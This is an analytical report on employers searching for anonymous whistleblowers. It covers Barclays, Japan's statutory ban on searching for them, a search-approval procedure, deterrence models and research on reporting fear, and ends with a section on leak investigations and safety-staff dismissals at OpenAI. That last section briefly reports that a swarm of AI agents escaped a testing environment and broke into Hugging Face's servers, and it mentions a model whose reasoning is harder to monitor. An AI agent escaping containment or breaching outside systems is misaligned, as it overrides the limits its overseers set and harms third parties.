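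When Compliance used the word in July 2016, the whistleblowing team had made no finding that the allegations were false or malicious. In September the team concluded that there was "nothing untoward", which came closer to finding the allegations false, but the PRA's account contains no finding of malice at any stage.

Staley was already sure that the First Letter was false and malicious, so in effect he made the two missing findings himself. People accused of something often believe, sometimes correctly, that their accuser is lying or has a grudge. If they could decide whether the exception applied, it would cover nearly every serious complaint, so it matters that Barclays gave that decision to a specialist team.

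The exception is hard to apply because investigators must decide whether someone they haven't identified acted with malice. They have to infer this from the report, and might do so if the author attached a forged document or claimed to have watched a meeting that never took place. The policy requires a finding of malice before any search, so investigators cannot identify the author first and then ask about their motives.

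"Malicious" is also a vague word. A clerk who hates the finance director may enjoy reporting a real fraud. Under Japanese rules, a report made for a "wrongful purpose" is not whistleblowing, and the Consumer Affairs Agency sensibly explains that this means seeking an illicit gain or trying to inflict unjustified harm. A reporter who also resents the employer, or hopes for an advantage in negotiations, does not have a wrongful purpose for that reason alone.

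Companies that want a malice exception would do better to require proof that the author knew the allegation was false. Investigators could rarely prove this about an unknown person, so some liars would remain anonymous. That is probably acceptable, because the employer can still clear anyone falsely accused.

### Japan's ban on searching

Barclays could change or overlook its own policy, but Japanese employers now face a statutory ban. Under Article 11-3 of Japanese Law Translation's *Whistleblower Protection Act* (2004), the government's English version of the amended law, an employer must not "demand without justifiable grounds the identity of a whistleblower" or "conduct any other ...". In the Japanese text, the exception for justifiable grounds applies to both prohibitions.

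The ban covers employers of every size. It protects company officers, as well as employees, temporary agency workers and freelancers who still work for the employer or left within the past year. It is also wider than the ban on retaliation. The Act protects someone who goes to a newspaper from dismissal only if they meet extra conditions, such as having reasonable grounds to believe the allegation. The Consumer Affairs Agency explains that employers must not search for whistleblowers even when those conditions are not met.

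Many anonymous letters still fall outside the Act. A report counts as whistleblowing only if it concerns a breach of one of the listed laws (509 as of June 2026), and the breach must carry a criminal or civil fine or be capable of leading to one. The First Letter at Barclays, whose writer claimed to be a shareholder, was about the hiring of an executive and would probably not have qualified. But an employer cannot tell from an unsigned letter whether a shareholder or an employee wrote it, so the safe course is to assume that the ban applies.

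#### What counts as a justifiable reason

The Consumer Affairs Agency says that searches are not permissible in principle and that justifiable reasons are very limited. Its handbook gives one example. A designated handler may ask about matters that could identify an anonymous reporter if the employer cannot carry out a necessary investigation or correct the problem without knowing the circumstances in which the reporter noticed the wrongdoing.

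This example gives employers much less freedom than it might seem to. The employer has formally appointed the handler to deal with reports, and the handler can be fined up to 300,000 yen for revealing a reporter's identity without just cause. The handler can seek only necessary information, and does so by asking questions, presumably of the reporter, who can refuse to answer. The example doesn't suggest that Security could read email or test an envelope for fingerprints.

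The handbook repeats the Act's own example of an unjustified search, which is demanding that a person say whether they are the whistleblower. A lawyer's newsletter for employers, Watanabe (2026), *Practical Responses to the Amended Whistleblower Protection Act*, gives more examples, warning managers against pressing subordinates about who made a report, asking a suspected reporter "was it you?", and searching email and chat excessively to identify someone. This advice does not bind a court, but it follows naturally from the wording of the Act.

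Watanabe also lists questions that investigators should avoid in interviews, including who the witness thinks made the report and who knows about the matter. Avoiding the second can be difficult, because an investigator looking into a cover-up may need to establish who knew what. It is safer to ask about the events themselves, such as who approved a shipment, since the answer helps to show whether the allegation is true. Asking witnesses who they have discussed the matter with mostly produces names of people who might have made the report. Watanabe notes that managers can break the ban with good intentions, for instance if they believe they cannot investigate without knowing who complained.

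#### Investigating without exposing the reporter

Before revising its guidelines, the Consumer Affairs Agency had to explain its approach to the Consumer Commission, a government advisory body. The commission's *Minutes of the 482nd Plenary Meeting* (2026) record its deputy chair, Kuroki, pointing out that investigating an allegation often makes it obvious who reported it, and that correcting the problem usually means telling the accused something about the allegation. The people who handle reports face a criminal penalty if they reveal the whistleblower's name, yet they can hardly do their job without giving clues.

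A draft of the official commentary on the guidelines, which Japan's Cabinet Office (2026) published for the same meeting, suggests ways to hide that a report prompted the investigation. Investigators can present it as a surprise audit, carry out dummy inquiries in other departments, wait for a regular inspection, or begin with peripheral matters. Some of this is deception, and staff who discover it may trust the company less. If the allegation is not urgent, waiting for a regular inspection avoids that problem.

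#### The ban has no penalty of its own

The Act sets no fine or prison sentence for breaking Article 11-3. Its main criminal penalties are for retaliation. A person who dismisses or disciplines someone for whistleblowing faces up to six months in prison or a fine of up to 300,000 yen, and the company faces a fine of up to 30 million yen. The Act also penalises handlers who reveal a reporter's identity, and employers that disobey an order to appoint handlers or obstruct an official inspection. A chief executive who searches for an author without finding or punishing anyone commits none of these offences.

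Breaking the ban can still have consequences. Companies with more than 300 employees must take measures to prevent searches, and take disciplinary or other suitable action against staff who carry them out. According to Baker McKenzie, the revised guidelines also require companies to tell staff about those measures. The Consumer Affairs Agency can recommend changes to a large company that fails in these duties, and can publicly name it if it ignores the recommendation without good reason. The agency cannot use these powers against national or local government, including prefectures such as Hyogo. Whistleblowers whose employer has searched for them can also go to court or use a mediation service.

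A search may also weaken an employer's position in a later dispute. Japanese courts will now presume that a dismissal or disciplinary measure within a year of a report was retaliation, unless the employer proves otherwise. Abe, Johns and Fukazawa (2025), in *Key Upcoming Changes to Japan's Whistleblower Protection Act*, warn that companies may find this hard. The best defence is that nobody involved in the decision knew who had made the report, and an employer that identifies the author through a search loses that defence.

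### Banning the search or punishing what follows

British whistleblowing law mainly lets workers bring claims against employers that mistreat them for reporting. The European Union's directive also requires penalties for revealing a whistleblower's identity, but neither system has a general rule against searching for the whistleblower.

The difference matters most when a search fails. Whoever wrote the First Letter kept their job, if they worked at Barclays, and nobody revealed their name. To complain of retaliation, they would have had to identify themselves and then show some harm. Under a ban like Japan's, an employer breaks the law as soon as it starts trying to identify a protected whistleblower, and a colleague who knows of the search can report it without knowing who the whistleblower is.

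A ban also helps the people ordered to carry out a search. A chief executive can overrule a security officer's opinion that a search is unwise. The officer can refuse more easily by saying that the search is illegal, even if the law sets no penalty.

Laws against retaliation, however, can compensate people who have lost their jobs, and they carry heavier punishments than bans on searching for the author. Courts may also find it easier to recognise a dismissal than to decide why somebody looked at an access log. A country has good reason to have both kinds of law, since they deal with different stages of the same problem. Japan attached criminal penalties only to retaliation, which is a weakness. It is too early to know how much this matters, because the ban on searching took effect only on 1 December 2026.

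### A procedure for deciding

An employer in any country can adopt the following procedure, whether or not the law requires it. The steps should come in this order.

1. **Treat the document as a report.** It keeps that status until the team responsible for whistleblowing rules otherwise in writing. This applies even if the document is rude, partly wrong, or apparently from an outsider. Nobody should start looking for the author while its status is uncertain.

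2. **Exclude anyone the document names.** They should hand over their copies and take no part in deciding what happens next. The same goes for anyone who would lose by the allegation being true, and for close relatives of the accused. If the chief executive is among them, the team should report to an outside director. The accused can still answer questions and say that they think the letter is malicious.

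3. **Require a written reason.** Whoever wants a search should state what the employer would do with the name and why it can't do that without the name. "To protect the company" is not specific enough. Many requests will probably end here, because the reason looks much weaker on paper.

4. **Choose the least intrusive step.** Investigators should first check the allegation against existing records, then send a message through the reporting channel. If these fail, they can ask the author for details that might reveal who they are. Reading private messages or collecting fingerprints should be out of the question unless there is a serious threat, in which case it is normally a job for the police.

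5. **Obtain independent approval.** The approver should be someone who did not request the search, has no stake in the allegation, and does not report to anybody who has. An outside director is suitable, or a lawyer from a firm that does not regularly work for the management. The approval should cover one specific step and expire on a set date. If the employer wants help from the police, the approver should also read the description of the letter that they will receive.

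6. **Keep a record.** It should include the request, the reason, the decision and what the search produced, and it should cover refusals as well. Only a few people should have access, because the record may contain clues to the author's identity. Security should not act without seeing the written approval, however senior the person asking.

The procedure takes time, but in a genuine emergency the approver can decide by telephone and write down the reasons the same day. A small company with no outside director can arrange in advance for an outside lawyer to act instead. A chief executive who ignores the procedure is a harder problem. No document can prevent that, but under the last step, somebody in Security would at least have to break a clear rule to help.

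### A worked case: a safety allegation with a trade secret attached

In a hypothetical case, the chair of a company that makes home batteries receives an anonymous letter alleging that the head of testing left 14 failed overheating tests out of a safety file. According to the letter, the company ran 120 tests but told the certification body about only 106. The author attached a page of test results and the formula for the liquid inside the cells, which is one of the company's most valuable secrets. The author also gives an anonymous email address and warns that they will go to the safety regulator in 30 days.

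The technical director, who signed the safety file, calls the letter theft and blackmail. He wants Security to find out who printed the formula.

The whistleblowing team logs the whole letter as a report, including the page with the formula. It excludes two people from handling the report: the head of testing, whom the letter names, and the technical director, who could lose his job if the file is false. The technical director returns his copy of the letter. Security is told in writing not to examine printer or access logs without approval.

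The company's chief lawyer then tries to write down a reason for the search. The strongest reason is that the formula might reach a competitor and the company needs the author's name to recover any copies. This is a serious concern, but so far the formula has gone only to the chair, and nothing suggests that a competitor has it. The warning about the regulator does not strengthen the case for a search, since regulators exist to receive such reports.

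An outside director refuses to allow a search of the printer logs. Nine people can open both documents, so if one person wrote the letter, at least eight of the suspects would be innocent. Three of the nine have complained openly about the tests, and managers would immediately suspect them. The logs would also not help anyone decide whether the batteries are safe.

The director approves three other steps. First, investigators compare the test database with the safety file, which takes an afternoon and does not require the author's help. Second, the team writes to the anonymous address to ask which tests are missing, why the formula matters, and that the author not send the formula to anyone except a regulator. Third, the company restricts everyone's access to the formula and sets up an alert that triggers if somebody sends it outside the company. The alert goes to an outside lawyer, who must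 ignore messages to regulators.

The database contains 120 tests, 14 of which are missing from the file. The author replies that the company changed the formula in March and that all the failures came afterwards. The page that had seemed to be evidence of theft turns out to be evidence of what caused the failures. The company, which still doesn't know who wrote the letter, stops selling the batteries and tells the certification body.

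Suppose that, two weeks later, a competitor reports that somebody has offered to sell it the formula. This separate act justifies an investigation because selling the formula to a competitor would not alert anyone to a danger. The company should open a separate file, involve the police, and try to find out who made the offer, but not who wrote to the chair, since they may be different people.

If the investigation identifies an engineer who also wrote the letter, the company can still discipline them for the attempted sale. It should be able to show that it would have treated any other employee the same way. In Japan, if the engineer's report qualified as whistleblowing and the company dismissed them within a year of it, a court would initially presume that the report was the reason.

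## Whether penalties deter unmasking

A written procedure, or a ban like Japan's, restrains a chief executive only if ignoring it looks costly. Economists usually treat this as a comparison of expected values, an approach that Gary Becker made standard in a 1968 paper on crime and punishment. A penalty deters someone from ordering a search when

*p × L > B*

Here *p* is the chance that the search is discovered and leads to a penalty, *L* is what the person would then lose, and *B* is the benefit they expect from searching.

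### Staley's figures in the model

Staley's two fines and £500,000 pay cut came to £1,142,430, about 25 percent of the annual income regulators used to calculate the fines. Nobody knows how often attempts to unmask whistleblowers come to light. If one in five did, the expected penalty would be about £228,500, or 5 percent of a year's income.

The one in five is an assumption, and the result moves in proportion to it:

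| Assumed chance of detection and penalty | Expected cost | Share of a year's income |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | £57,100 | 1.2% |
| 10% | £114,200 | 2.5% |
| 20% | £228,500 | 5.0% |
| 50% | £571,200 | 12.4% |
| 100% | £1,142,400 | 24.9% |

Whether 5 percent is enough depends on how much the searcher values the name. The PRA found no evidence that Staley gained money from the search, but he thought the letters threatened a friend and his hiring strategy. If a search is worth a month's pay to an executive, a penalty like Staley's deters it only when the executive puts the chance of being caught above one in three. If the chance is one in five, the penalty would have to be five months' pay.

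Employers also can't be sure that a search will succeed. Of the five employers whose searches investigators have reconstructed, only Hyogo's government found the author. An executive who expects a search to fail should value it less, so even a modest penalty might prevent a round of fingerprinting. Reading staff email is harder to deter because it costs less and is more likely to work.

One in five is probably also too high, because a search can come to light without anyone being penalised. All five searches became public, but only at Barclays is the person who ordered the search known to have paid a financial penalty. If one search in five came to light, and one in five of those led to a penalty like Staley's, the expected penalty would be about £46,000, or 1 percent of a year's income. Five cases are too few for a reliable estimate.

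The model also assumes that people know they are breaking a rule. Staley said he thought he had clearance, and the deputy governor of Hyogo testified that he did not know the law protected the author. Someone who believes a search is allowed expects no penalty, however large the official maximum. Such people can still learn the rule from a published case, and for that purpose the publicity probably matters more than the size of the penalty. Staley had no such case to learn from in 2016, so his search is not evidence that a known penalty fails to deter.

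### Why a fine on the employer may not reach the person

New York fined Barclays, not Staley, $15 million. An executive who owned 0.1% of a company's shares would bear about $15,000 of a fine that size.

A board can pass the cost on to the executive by cutting their pay or dismissing them, but nothing forces it to, and directors who have publicly backed a chief executive have a reason not to. Barclays (2017) announced that Staley would receive a formal written reprimand and a pay cut. The board set the amount of the cut in May 2018, seven months before the New York fine, so the cut did not pass any of that fine on to him.

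Fines on employers are still useful because they give directors a reason to spend money on controls and give compliance officers an argument to use with executives who do not care about the policy. They are also a more direct deterrent to a search that serves the company, such as one meant to protect it from a regulator, than to one that serves an executive's private interest.

Penalties can backfire, though, because a board that discovers a past search for a whistleblower's identity may say nothing if it expects a heavy fine. Regulators can reduce that risk by punishing concealment and rewarding disclosure, and New York's regulator did some of both. It counted the bank's delay in reporting as a violation, but Orrick notes that it also acknowledged the bank's "substantial cooperation", including hiring an outside consultant to review the whistleblowing programme.

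### Costs that the calculation leaves out

Losing the job could matter more than the fine. Suppose an executive who is caught has a one-in-ten chance of dismissal, and dismissal would cost two years' pay. That adds 20 percent of a year's pay to the expected loss if caught. With a one-in-five chance of being caught, the total expected cost rises from 5 to 9 percent of a year's pay. But executives estimate the risk of dismissal partly from what happened to others, such as Staley, who kept his job.

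Barclays later cancelled £17.8 million of Staley's deferred pay and share awards after he misled regulators about his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein, according to MoneyAM's *Barclays nixes ex-CEO Staley’s bonuses after FCA’s Epstein judgement*. That is nearly 16 times what the search for the letter writer cost him. At a one-in-five chance of detection, the expected cost of such a loss is about 78 percent of a year's income. Few people would risk that much to learn who wrote a letter. Deferred awards are a practical source of penalties because the employer has not yet paid them out.

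Damage to reputation is harder to measure than a fine. The Bank of England, which includes the PRA, described the publication of the two notices as a censure in addition to the fines. Such a censure may hurt a prominent executive more than losing a few months' pay, though it evidently does not always end a career.

A failed search can also publicise the allegation. The Barclays whistleblowing team formally closed both cases on 9 January 2017, having found nothing untoward. Without the search, the letters would probably have stayed in a compliance file. Staley had wanted to protect a colleague from an unfair attack, but his search brought it international attention. When Personnel Today reported Staley's fine, it named the executive whose hiring the First Letter had questioned and described his friendship with Staley. A letter to one widower likewise became a national story after the search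 at West Suffolk.

This may be the best argument to put to an angry executive because it appeals to the motive behind the search. But like the fine, it does little to deter someone who is confident that nobody will find out.

### What brings a search to light

No internal control is known to have exposed the search in any of the five cases. Complaints by current or former staff exposed the searches at Barclays, West Suffolk and WIPO, though at WIPO this took more than six years. Outside investigations seem to have exposed the other two.

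The number of people who know about a search is probably the most important factor in whether it is exposed. If each of *n* people independently has a chance *r* of telling an outsider, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*. With *r* at 5 percent, a search that two people know about has a 10 percent chance of exposure. With ten people the chance is 40 percent, and with the 131 staff who received letters at West Suffolk it is over 99 percent. In practice people's decisions are not independent, because a security team that is loyal to its boss may all keep quiet. Even so, a search by two people reading email on the company's own system is among the least likely to be exposed, though it is also among the most likely to find the author.

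It also helps if someone outside the employer can compel answers. The SEC and the Hyogo assembly could demand evidence, whereas the UN's investigators could not make the Swiss police cooperate. A penalty needs this power because investigators who discover a search must still find out who ordered it.

Records make that step much easier. The warnings to Staley were not recorded, so what he had understood could be disputed. But he asked Security for news by text message, and the PRA could date the second search almost to the day. HomeStreet's lawyer emailed the company's offer to Executive A's lawyer.

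Routine questions make the discovery of unmasking attempts depend less on luck. Somebody at Barclays, for instance, had to ask about searches for whistleblowers to complete the bank's annual reports to the British regulators. Without such a duty, discovery depends on an employee willing to take a risk.

At Barclays, the employee who exposed the search was probably another anonymous letter writer. If a search frightens staff into silence, the next one is less likely to come to light and so less risky to order. How strongly fear affects reporting therefore matters for deterrence as well as for the original allegations.

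### What fear of exposure does to reporting

*The Effects of Regulators’ Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) cites a 2023 survey of almost 4,000 employees, 59 percent of whom believed that their identity would become known even if they reported anonymously. These beliefs do not establish how many people keep quiet as a result, but an experiment in Bangladesh comes closer.

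For *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues worked with a large garment manufacturer that wanted to measure harassment by supervisors. According to J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials, the researchers randomly assigned 2,245 workers to nine groups, which answered telephone surveys designed in different ways (*A Safer Monitoring Tool to Help Workers Report Harassment in Bangladesh*). Some surveys used "hard garbling", in which the system automatically records a random subset of answers as complaints, so a recorded complaint does not prove that the worker made one.

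Suppose 60 of 1,000 workers really complain, and the system changes one in five "no" answers to "yes". The employer sees 248 complaints, of which 60 are real and 188 are false ones from the other 940 workers. If a manager looks up one worker's recorded complaint, there is only about a 24 percent chance that it is real. Researchers who know the garbling rate can still calculate the true total of 60.

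Garbling the answers raised reports of physical harassment by 290 percent, from 1.5 percent of workers under direct questioning. Reports of sexual harassment rose by 271 percent from 1.8 percent, and reports of threatening behaviour by 45 percent from 9.9 percent. If the garbled answers are accurate, direct questions missed nearly three quarters of the physical and sexual harassment that workers were willing to disclose. Removing questions about the worker's supervisor had a smaller effect, which Princeton University (2023) describes as only marginally significant for reports of physical harassment.

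The experiment assigned the surveys at random, so it is good evidence that people hold back when an answer can be traced to them. However, these workers all worked for one company, and they were answering a survey rather than writing to a director.

Two American studies examine retaliation by looking at what it costs workers. Dismissal hurts less when unemployment benefits are generous, so if fear of dismissal keeps workers quiet, higher benefits should lead to more complaints. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) found that after large increases in benefits, employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator, and the regulator found more violations. The effect was concentrated in firms where retaliation seemed more likely, such as those with poor employee relations. That pattern is hard to explain if workers complained more only because losing a job for any reason would hurt them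 less.

*Why is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported?* (Dahl and Knepper, 2021; published in the American Economic Review in March 2026) examined the reverse case. North Carolina cut its unemployment benefits by 50 percent after the 2008 recession. The selectivity of sexual harassment charges, roughly how strong a case has to be before a worker files it, then rose by more than 30 percent, probably because workers with weaker but possibly genuine cases stopped filing.

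Both studies support the claim that the expected harm from retaliation affects how many people report. Neither observed what happens after staff see a colleague punished or learn that their employer has been trying to identify an anonymous author. A search raises the expected harm, so it probably reduces reporting, but nobody can use these figures to calculate how many letters Staley's search prevented.

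Heese and Leonelli come closest to measuring how publicizing a penalty affects reporting. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration issued press releases about safety violations when the fine exceeded a threshold. Using 554 press releases from 2003 to 2023, Heese and Leonelli compared firms in counties with a press release to firms in the same industry and state, but in counties where the fine for a violation fell below the threshold. Whistleblower tips rose by about 15 percent after a release, or about 400 extra tips in total.

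The effect disappeared after about six months. It appeared only when news outlets covered the release, and mainly in states with high union membership, where workers presumably fear retaliation less. The penalties were for unsafe workplaces, not for trying to unmask whistleblowers, so applying the result to a case like Barclays is a guess. If it carries over, publicity about a fine for unmasking would encourage some people to report, including people who know of another attempt to unmask someone, but one famous case would not sustain that effect for years.

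### Reading the share of anonymous reports

Compliance companies publish figures on anonymous reporting that seem to show how whistleblowers' fear changes over time. The largest set is in NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026), which covers 2.37 million reports to 4,052 organisations. At the median organisation, 55 percent of reports in 2025 were anonymous, up from 54 percent in 2024. Safecall (2026), another provider, says 56 percent of its cases are anonymous and that this share has increased by 9 percent since 2019.

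Gregory Keating of the law firm Littler attributes the increase to job insecurity, general instability and fear of retaliation. He cites a third provider, Ethico, which found a 5 percent drop in reporters who gave their names. His explanation is plausible, but the anonymous share can also rise because more people trust the anonymous channel. Suppose a company receives 100 signed and 100 anonymous reports in a year. If 20 of the people who would have signed report anonymously instead, probably out of fear, the anonymous share rises from 50 to 60 percent. It also reaches 60 percent if all 100 people still sign and 50 others who used to keep quiet start reporting anonymously because they now trust the channel.

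The total number of reports helps to distinguish between these explanations. At NAVEX's median organisation, reports per 100 employees rose from 1.57 to 1.65. Splitting those totals by the anonymous share, a rough method with medians, suggests that anonymous reports rose from about 0.85 to 0.91 and signed ones from about 0.72 to 0.74. The rise in both fits the reassuring explanation slightly better, whereas Ethico's figure fits Keating's.

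The shift to online reporting also makes the anonymous share harder to read as a measure of fear. In NAVEX's data, the median anonymous share is 71 percent for online reports and 50 percent for telephone reports. At those rates, if an organisation's reports moved from half online to 70 percent online, its anonymous share would rise by about four percentage points even if people were no more frightened than before.

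More encouragingly, 31 percent of anonymous reporters at the median organisation returned to the system to follow up, compared with 26 percent a year earlier. People who expected their employer to try to identify them would probably not return. But all these figures come from companies that sell reporting systems, and none of them include people who never made a report.

### The missing study

None of this research measures whether penalties reduce unmasking itself. Such a study would be difficult because researchers can count only the searches that come to light, and a penalty may both discourage executives from searching and encourage staff to report searches. A large fine might therefore have worked even if regulators recorded more attempts afterward. If they recorded none for ten years, executives might have stopped or become more careful.

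There is no way to tell whether the penalties of 2018 deterred anyone. The case for penalties rests on the model and on indirect evidence, and both support working on detection first. In the model, doubling the chance of detection has the same effect as doubling the penalty. Detection also helps when the penalty deters nobody, because a director who learns of a search early can stop it.

Japan could provide better evidence, because only companies with more than 300 employees have a full legal duty to take measures against searches for whistleblowers. Researchers could survey workers at companies just above and just below that size, asking whether they know of a search and whether they would report wrongdoing. The comparison would be more convincing with a survey from before the ban. It would test a fairly weak sanction, but it could detect searches that never became scandals.

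## Leak investigations at AI companies

AI could allow one person to search for a leaker alone, and a search that few people know about is hard to detect. In February 2026, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's security staff use a special version of ChatGPT to look for the sources of news stories. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, the report relied on one unnamed person familiar with the matter.

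When an article about OpenAI's internal affairs appears, security staff reportedly give its text to a tool that can search internal documents and employees' email and Slack messages. The tool finds files and channels that contain the published information and lists who had access to them.

The story rests on one unnamed source, which is weak evidence, but it is plausible. OpenAI engineers had recently presented an internal AI agent that uses Slack messages and shared documents, and lets employees analyse company data by asking questions in ordinary language. The Decoder suggests that the leak-investigation tool could be built on this agent. Nobody has confirmed that, or reported that the tool has identified a source.

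### Why software makes a search cheaper

Staley's search for the writer of the First Letter took weeks and needed a postal inspector's help, but produced only the details of a postage purchase. A single security officer with a tool like the one The Information described could probably get a list of possible sources the same day, without outside help.

Language models reduce the work of a leak investigation largely by helping to compare lists of who had access to the leaked information. Suppose a newspaper article contains three facts from inside a company. The first is in a document that 300 employees can open, the second in one that 80 can open, and the third in a chat channel with 40 members. Perhaps only eight people are on all three lists. An investigator could work this out by hand, but would first have to find the right documents among many thousands. A language model is good at finding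 them because it can match a journalist's paraphrase to the original passage even when the two share few words.

All eight people may be innocent. The journalist may have had two sources, neither of whom knew all three facts, or the source may have heard about a document over lunch without having access to it. West Suffolk's list of people who had opened a patient's records could also have left out the source. A list from an AI tool could do more harm than a printed access log if managers trust it more.

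Employers can also search more often when searching takes little effort. A chief executive who needs a postal inspector's help will probably pursue only the letters that upset him most. If a search takes an afternoon, a security team can run one after every article, whether it revealed a product launch or a danger to the public. The search is also less likely to be exposed, because fewer people need to know about it.

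An AI company may already hold most of the evidence it would need to identify a leaker. OpenAI's privacy policy for staff in the United States and Canada (2023) lists work emails, use of the company's systems and software, activity on company devices, building access and security video among the information it collects. OpenAI also collects fingerprint and handprint scans to control entry to its offices, whereas West Suffolk Hospital had to ask its suspects for fingerprints.

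The policy allows OpenAI to use personal information for workplace investigations and to prevent the loss of company data. It rules out using the information for automated decision making. A tool that only suggests names arguably complies, since a person decides what to do next. The policy is from February 2023, so OpenAI may have replaced it. Many large employers collect similar data.

### The dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026

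OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around 1 October 2026. The company and the three disagree about the reasons. Much of the public information about the investigation comes from newspaper reports that OpenAI has not confirmed in detail.

Two of them had helped investigate an embarrassing incident. In July, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni worked on OpenAI's own investigation and that Korbak was METR's technical contact. Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

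On 1 September, The Information published an article about security concerns over OpenAI's new model, Astra. The model reportedly uses a design that improves its performance but makes its reasoning less visible. This matters for safety because researchers read a model's written reasoning to check for misbehavior.

OpenAI reportedly treated the article as a possible leak and tried to trace its source. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), drawing on The Wall Street Journal, reports that in September security staff summoned the researchers, asked them to unlock their own phones, and then wanted to see their messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher outside the company, partly through self-deleting messages. If those messages no longer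 exist, neither side can easily prove what was in them.

#### What OpenAI has said

OpenAI has described its reasons only in general terms. It first said the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It later told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but did not connect the dismissals to the Hugging Face incident or to METR. On 9 October it called the matter a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

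*OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. If so, the company had a legitimate interest in controlling it and a good reason not to describe it in public.

#### What the three have said

Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He says that the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard took his badge and walked him out. He says talking to METR was his job. This is a good defense if OpenAI objected to the contact itself, but it does not settle whether he shared something he was not supposed to.

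Wang says the reason OpenAI gave her was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company gave her access for recruiting work, and when she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department didn't. A record of her request should exist, so hers is probably the easiest of the three accounts for an independent investigator to check.

Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. Free Press Journal also quotes him as saying he was dismissed for speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He worked with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and the three say he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

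On 8 October, the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. They denied leaking concerns about monitoring Astra to The Information or doing anything wrong in their dealings with METR. They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors less access. They also wrote that the abrupt dismissals, and what people had since said about them inside and outside the company, were making current employees afraid to speak.

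#### How much the case proves

None of the three is known to have been an anonymous whistleblower. They worked on safety under their own names and deny being the source for the article, and OpenAI has not publicly accused them of it. US congressman Greg Casar wrote that it looked as if OpenAI was firing whistleblowers. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, said he had no firm opinion of the dismissals but knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside safety groups, according to Nolan.

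The search for the article's source is a separate matter from the dismissals. OpenAI was trying to unmask a whistleblower if the source, whoever it was, was warning the public that people might lose the ability to supervise a powerful model, but it was conducting an ordinary leak investigation if the source was passing on a valuable technique. The article could have done both, because the same design improved the model and raised the concern. This problem is common at AI companies, where explaining a danger may mean describing a trade secret.

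Inspecting employees' phones, as OpenAI reportedly did, would not help establish whether Astra was harder to monitor. OpenAI could answer that it already knew how Astra worked and only needed to investigate the leak. That answer is reasonable if someone independent of the people who chose the design had already considered the concern, but there is no public record of whether anyone did.

The search also seems to have moved beyond its original target, a journalist's source. By the various accounts, it ended with messages to an outside researcher, communication with an auditor and access to an executive's mailbox. OpenAI has not said that it found the source. An employer that closely examines a few people's phones and accounts will often find that they broke some rule, even if they did not do what it first suspected. The breaches may still be serious. Most technology companies would have good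 reason to dismiss someone for sending model designs to an outsider.

The case is fairly good evidence that employees who talk to outside auditors as part of their job can come under suspicion for how they do it. It is not good evidence that OpenAI punishes people for raising concerns, because the company denies this and the public cannot see either side's evidence. It also provides no evidence of how well the reported ChatGPT tool works, since no published account connects the tool with this investigation.

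The public does not know who ordered OpenAI's search, whether that person had approved Astra's design, or whether a lawyer or director reviewed the request to unlock phones. In the Barclays case, regulators eventually compelled answers to questions like these.

#### Whether staff are now afraid to speak

The claim that OpenAI's employees are afraid comes from three people the company had just dismissed. They presumably still had friends there, but they also had an interest in presenting their dismissal as a threat to everyone. No survey has tested the claim.

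*Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes leading researchers at AI companies openly challenging their executives. More than 1,000 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the "pacing the frontier" petition. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly attacked its safety practices, several colleagues who still worked there endorsed his concerns.

The best-known researchers are hard to replace, and some have pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, so they can more safely criticise their employer under their own names. Contractors and junior engineers lack that protection and are more likely to need an anonymous channel. Curi read the October dismissals as a signal that OpenAI would tolerate only so much dissent. Employees could draw the same conclusion even if the company's reasons were sound, because OpenAI did not explain what dissent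 it would accept.

#### The dismissals of 2024

OpenAI had fired researchers over alleged leaks before. In April 2024, it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on a safety team, and Pavel Izmailov, who worked on AI reasoning and had spent time on safety. Woo and Palazzolo, who broke the story for The Information, wrote that it was not clear what the two had allegedly leaked.

Aschenbrenner later said he had shared a document about safety and security measures with outside researchers after removing sensitive information, and that such sharing was normal at OpenAI at the time. According to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, OpenAI reportedly objected to a line about planning for AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people) by 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner replied that OpenAI had already published a similar timeline.

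Before OpenAI dismissed him over an alleged leak, Aschenbrenner had written to the board under his own name that the company was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. The order of events does not establish that his warning led to his dismissal. As in 2026, the dispute was partly about where ordinary discussion with outside researchers ended and leaking began, and a clear written rule might have prevented some of it.

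### Why AI companies are hiring investigators

OpenAI and Anthropic have both expanded their insider-risk teams, which look for theft, leaks or sabotage by people inside the company. The best available figures come from Revelio Labs, an employment data analysis company, and were reported by Miao (2026) on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Anthropic recruited 33 people for this work in 2026 by late November, compared with 14 in 2025, and OpenAI recruited 22, compared with nine.

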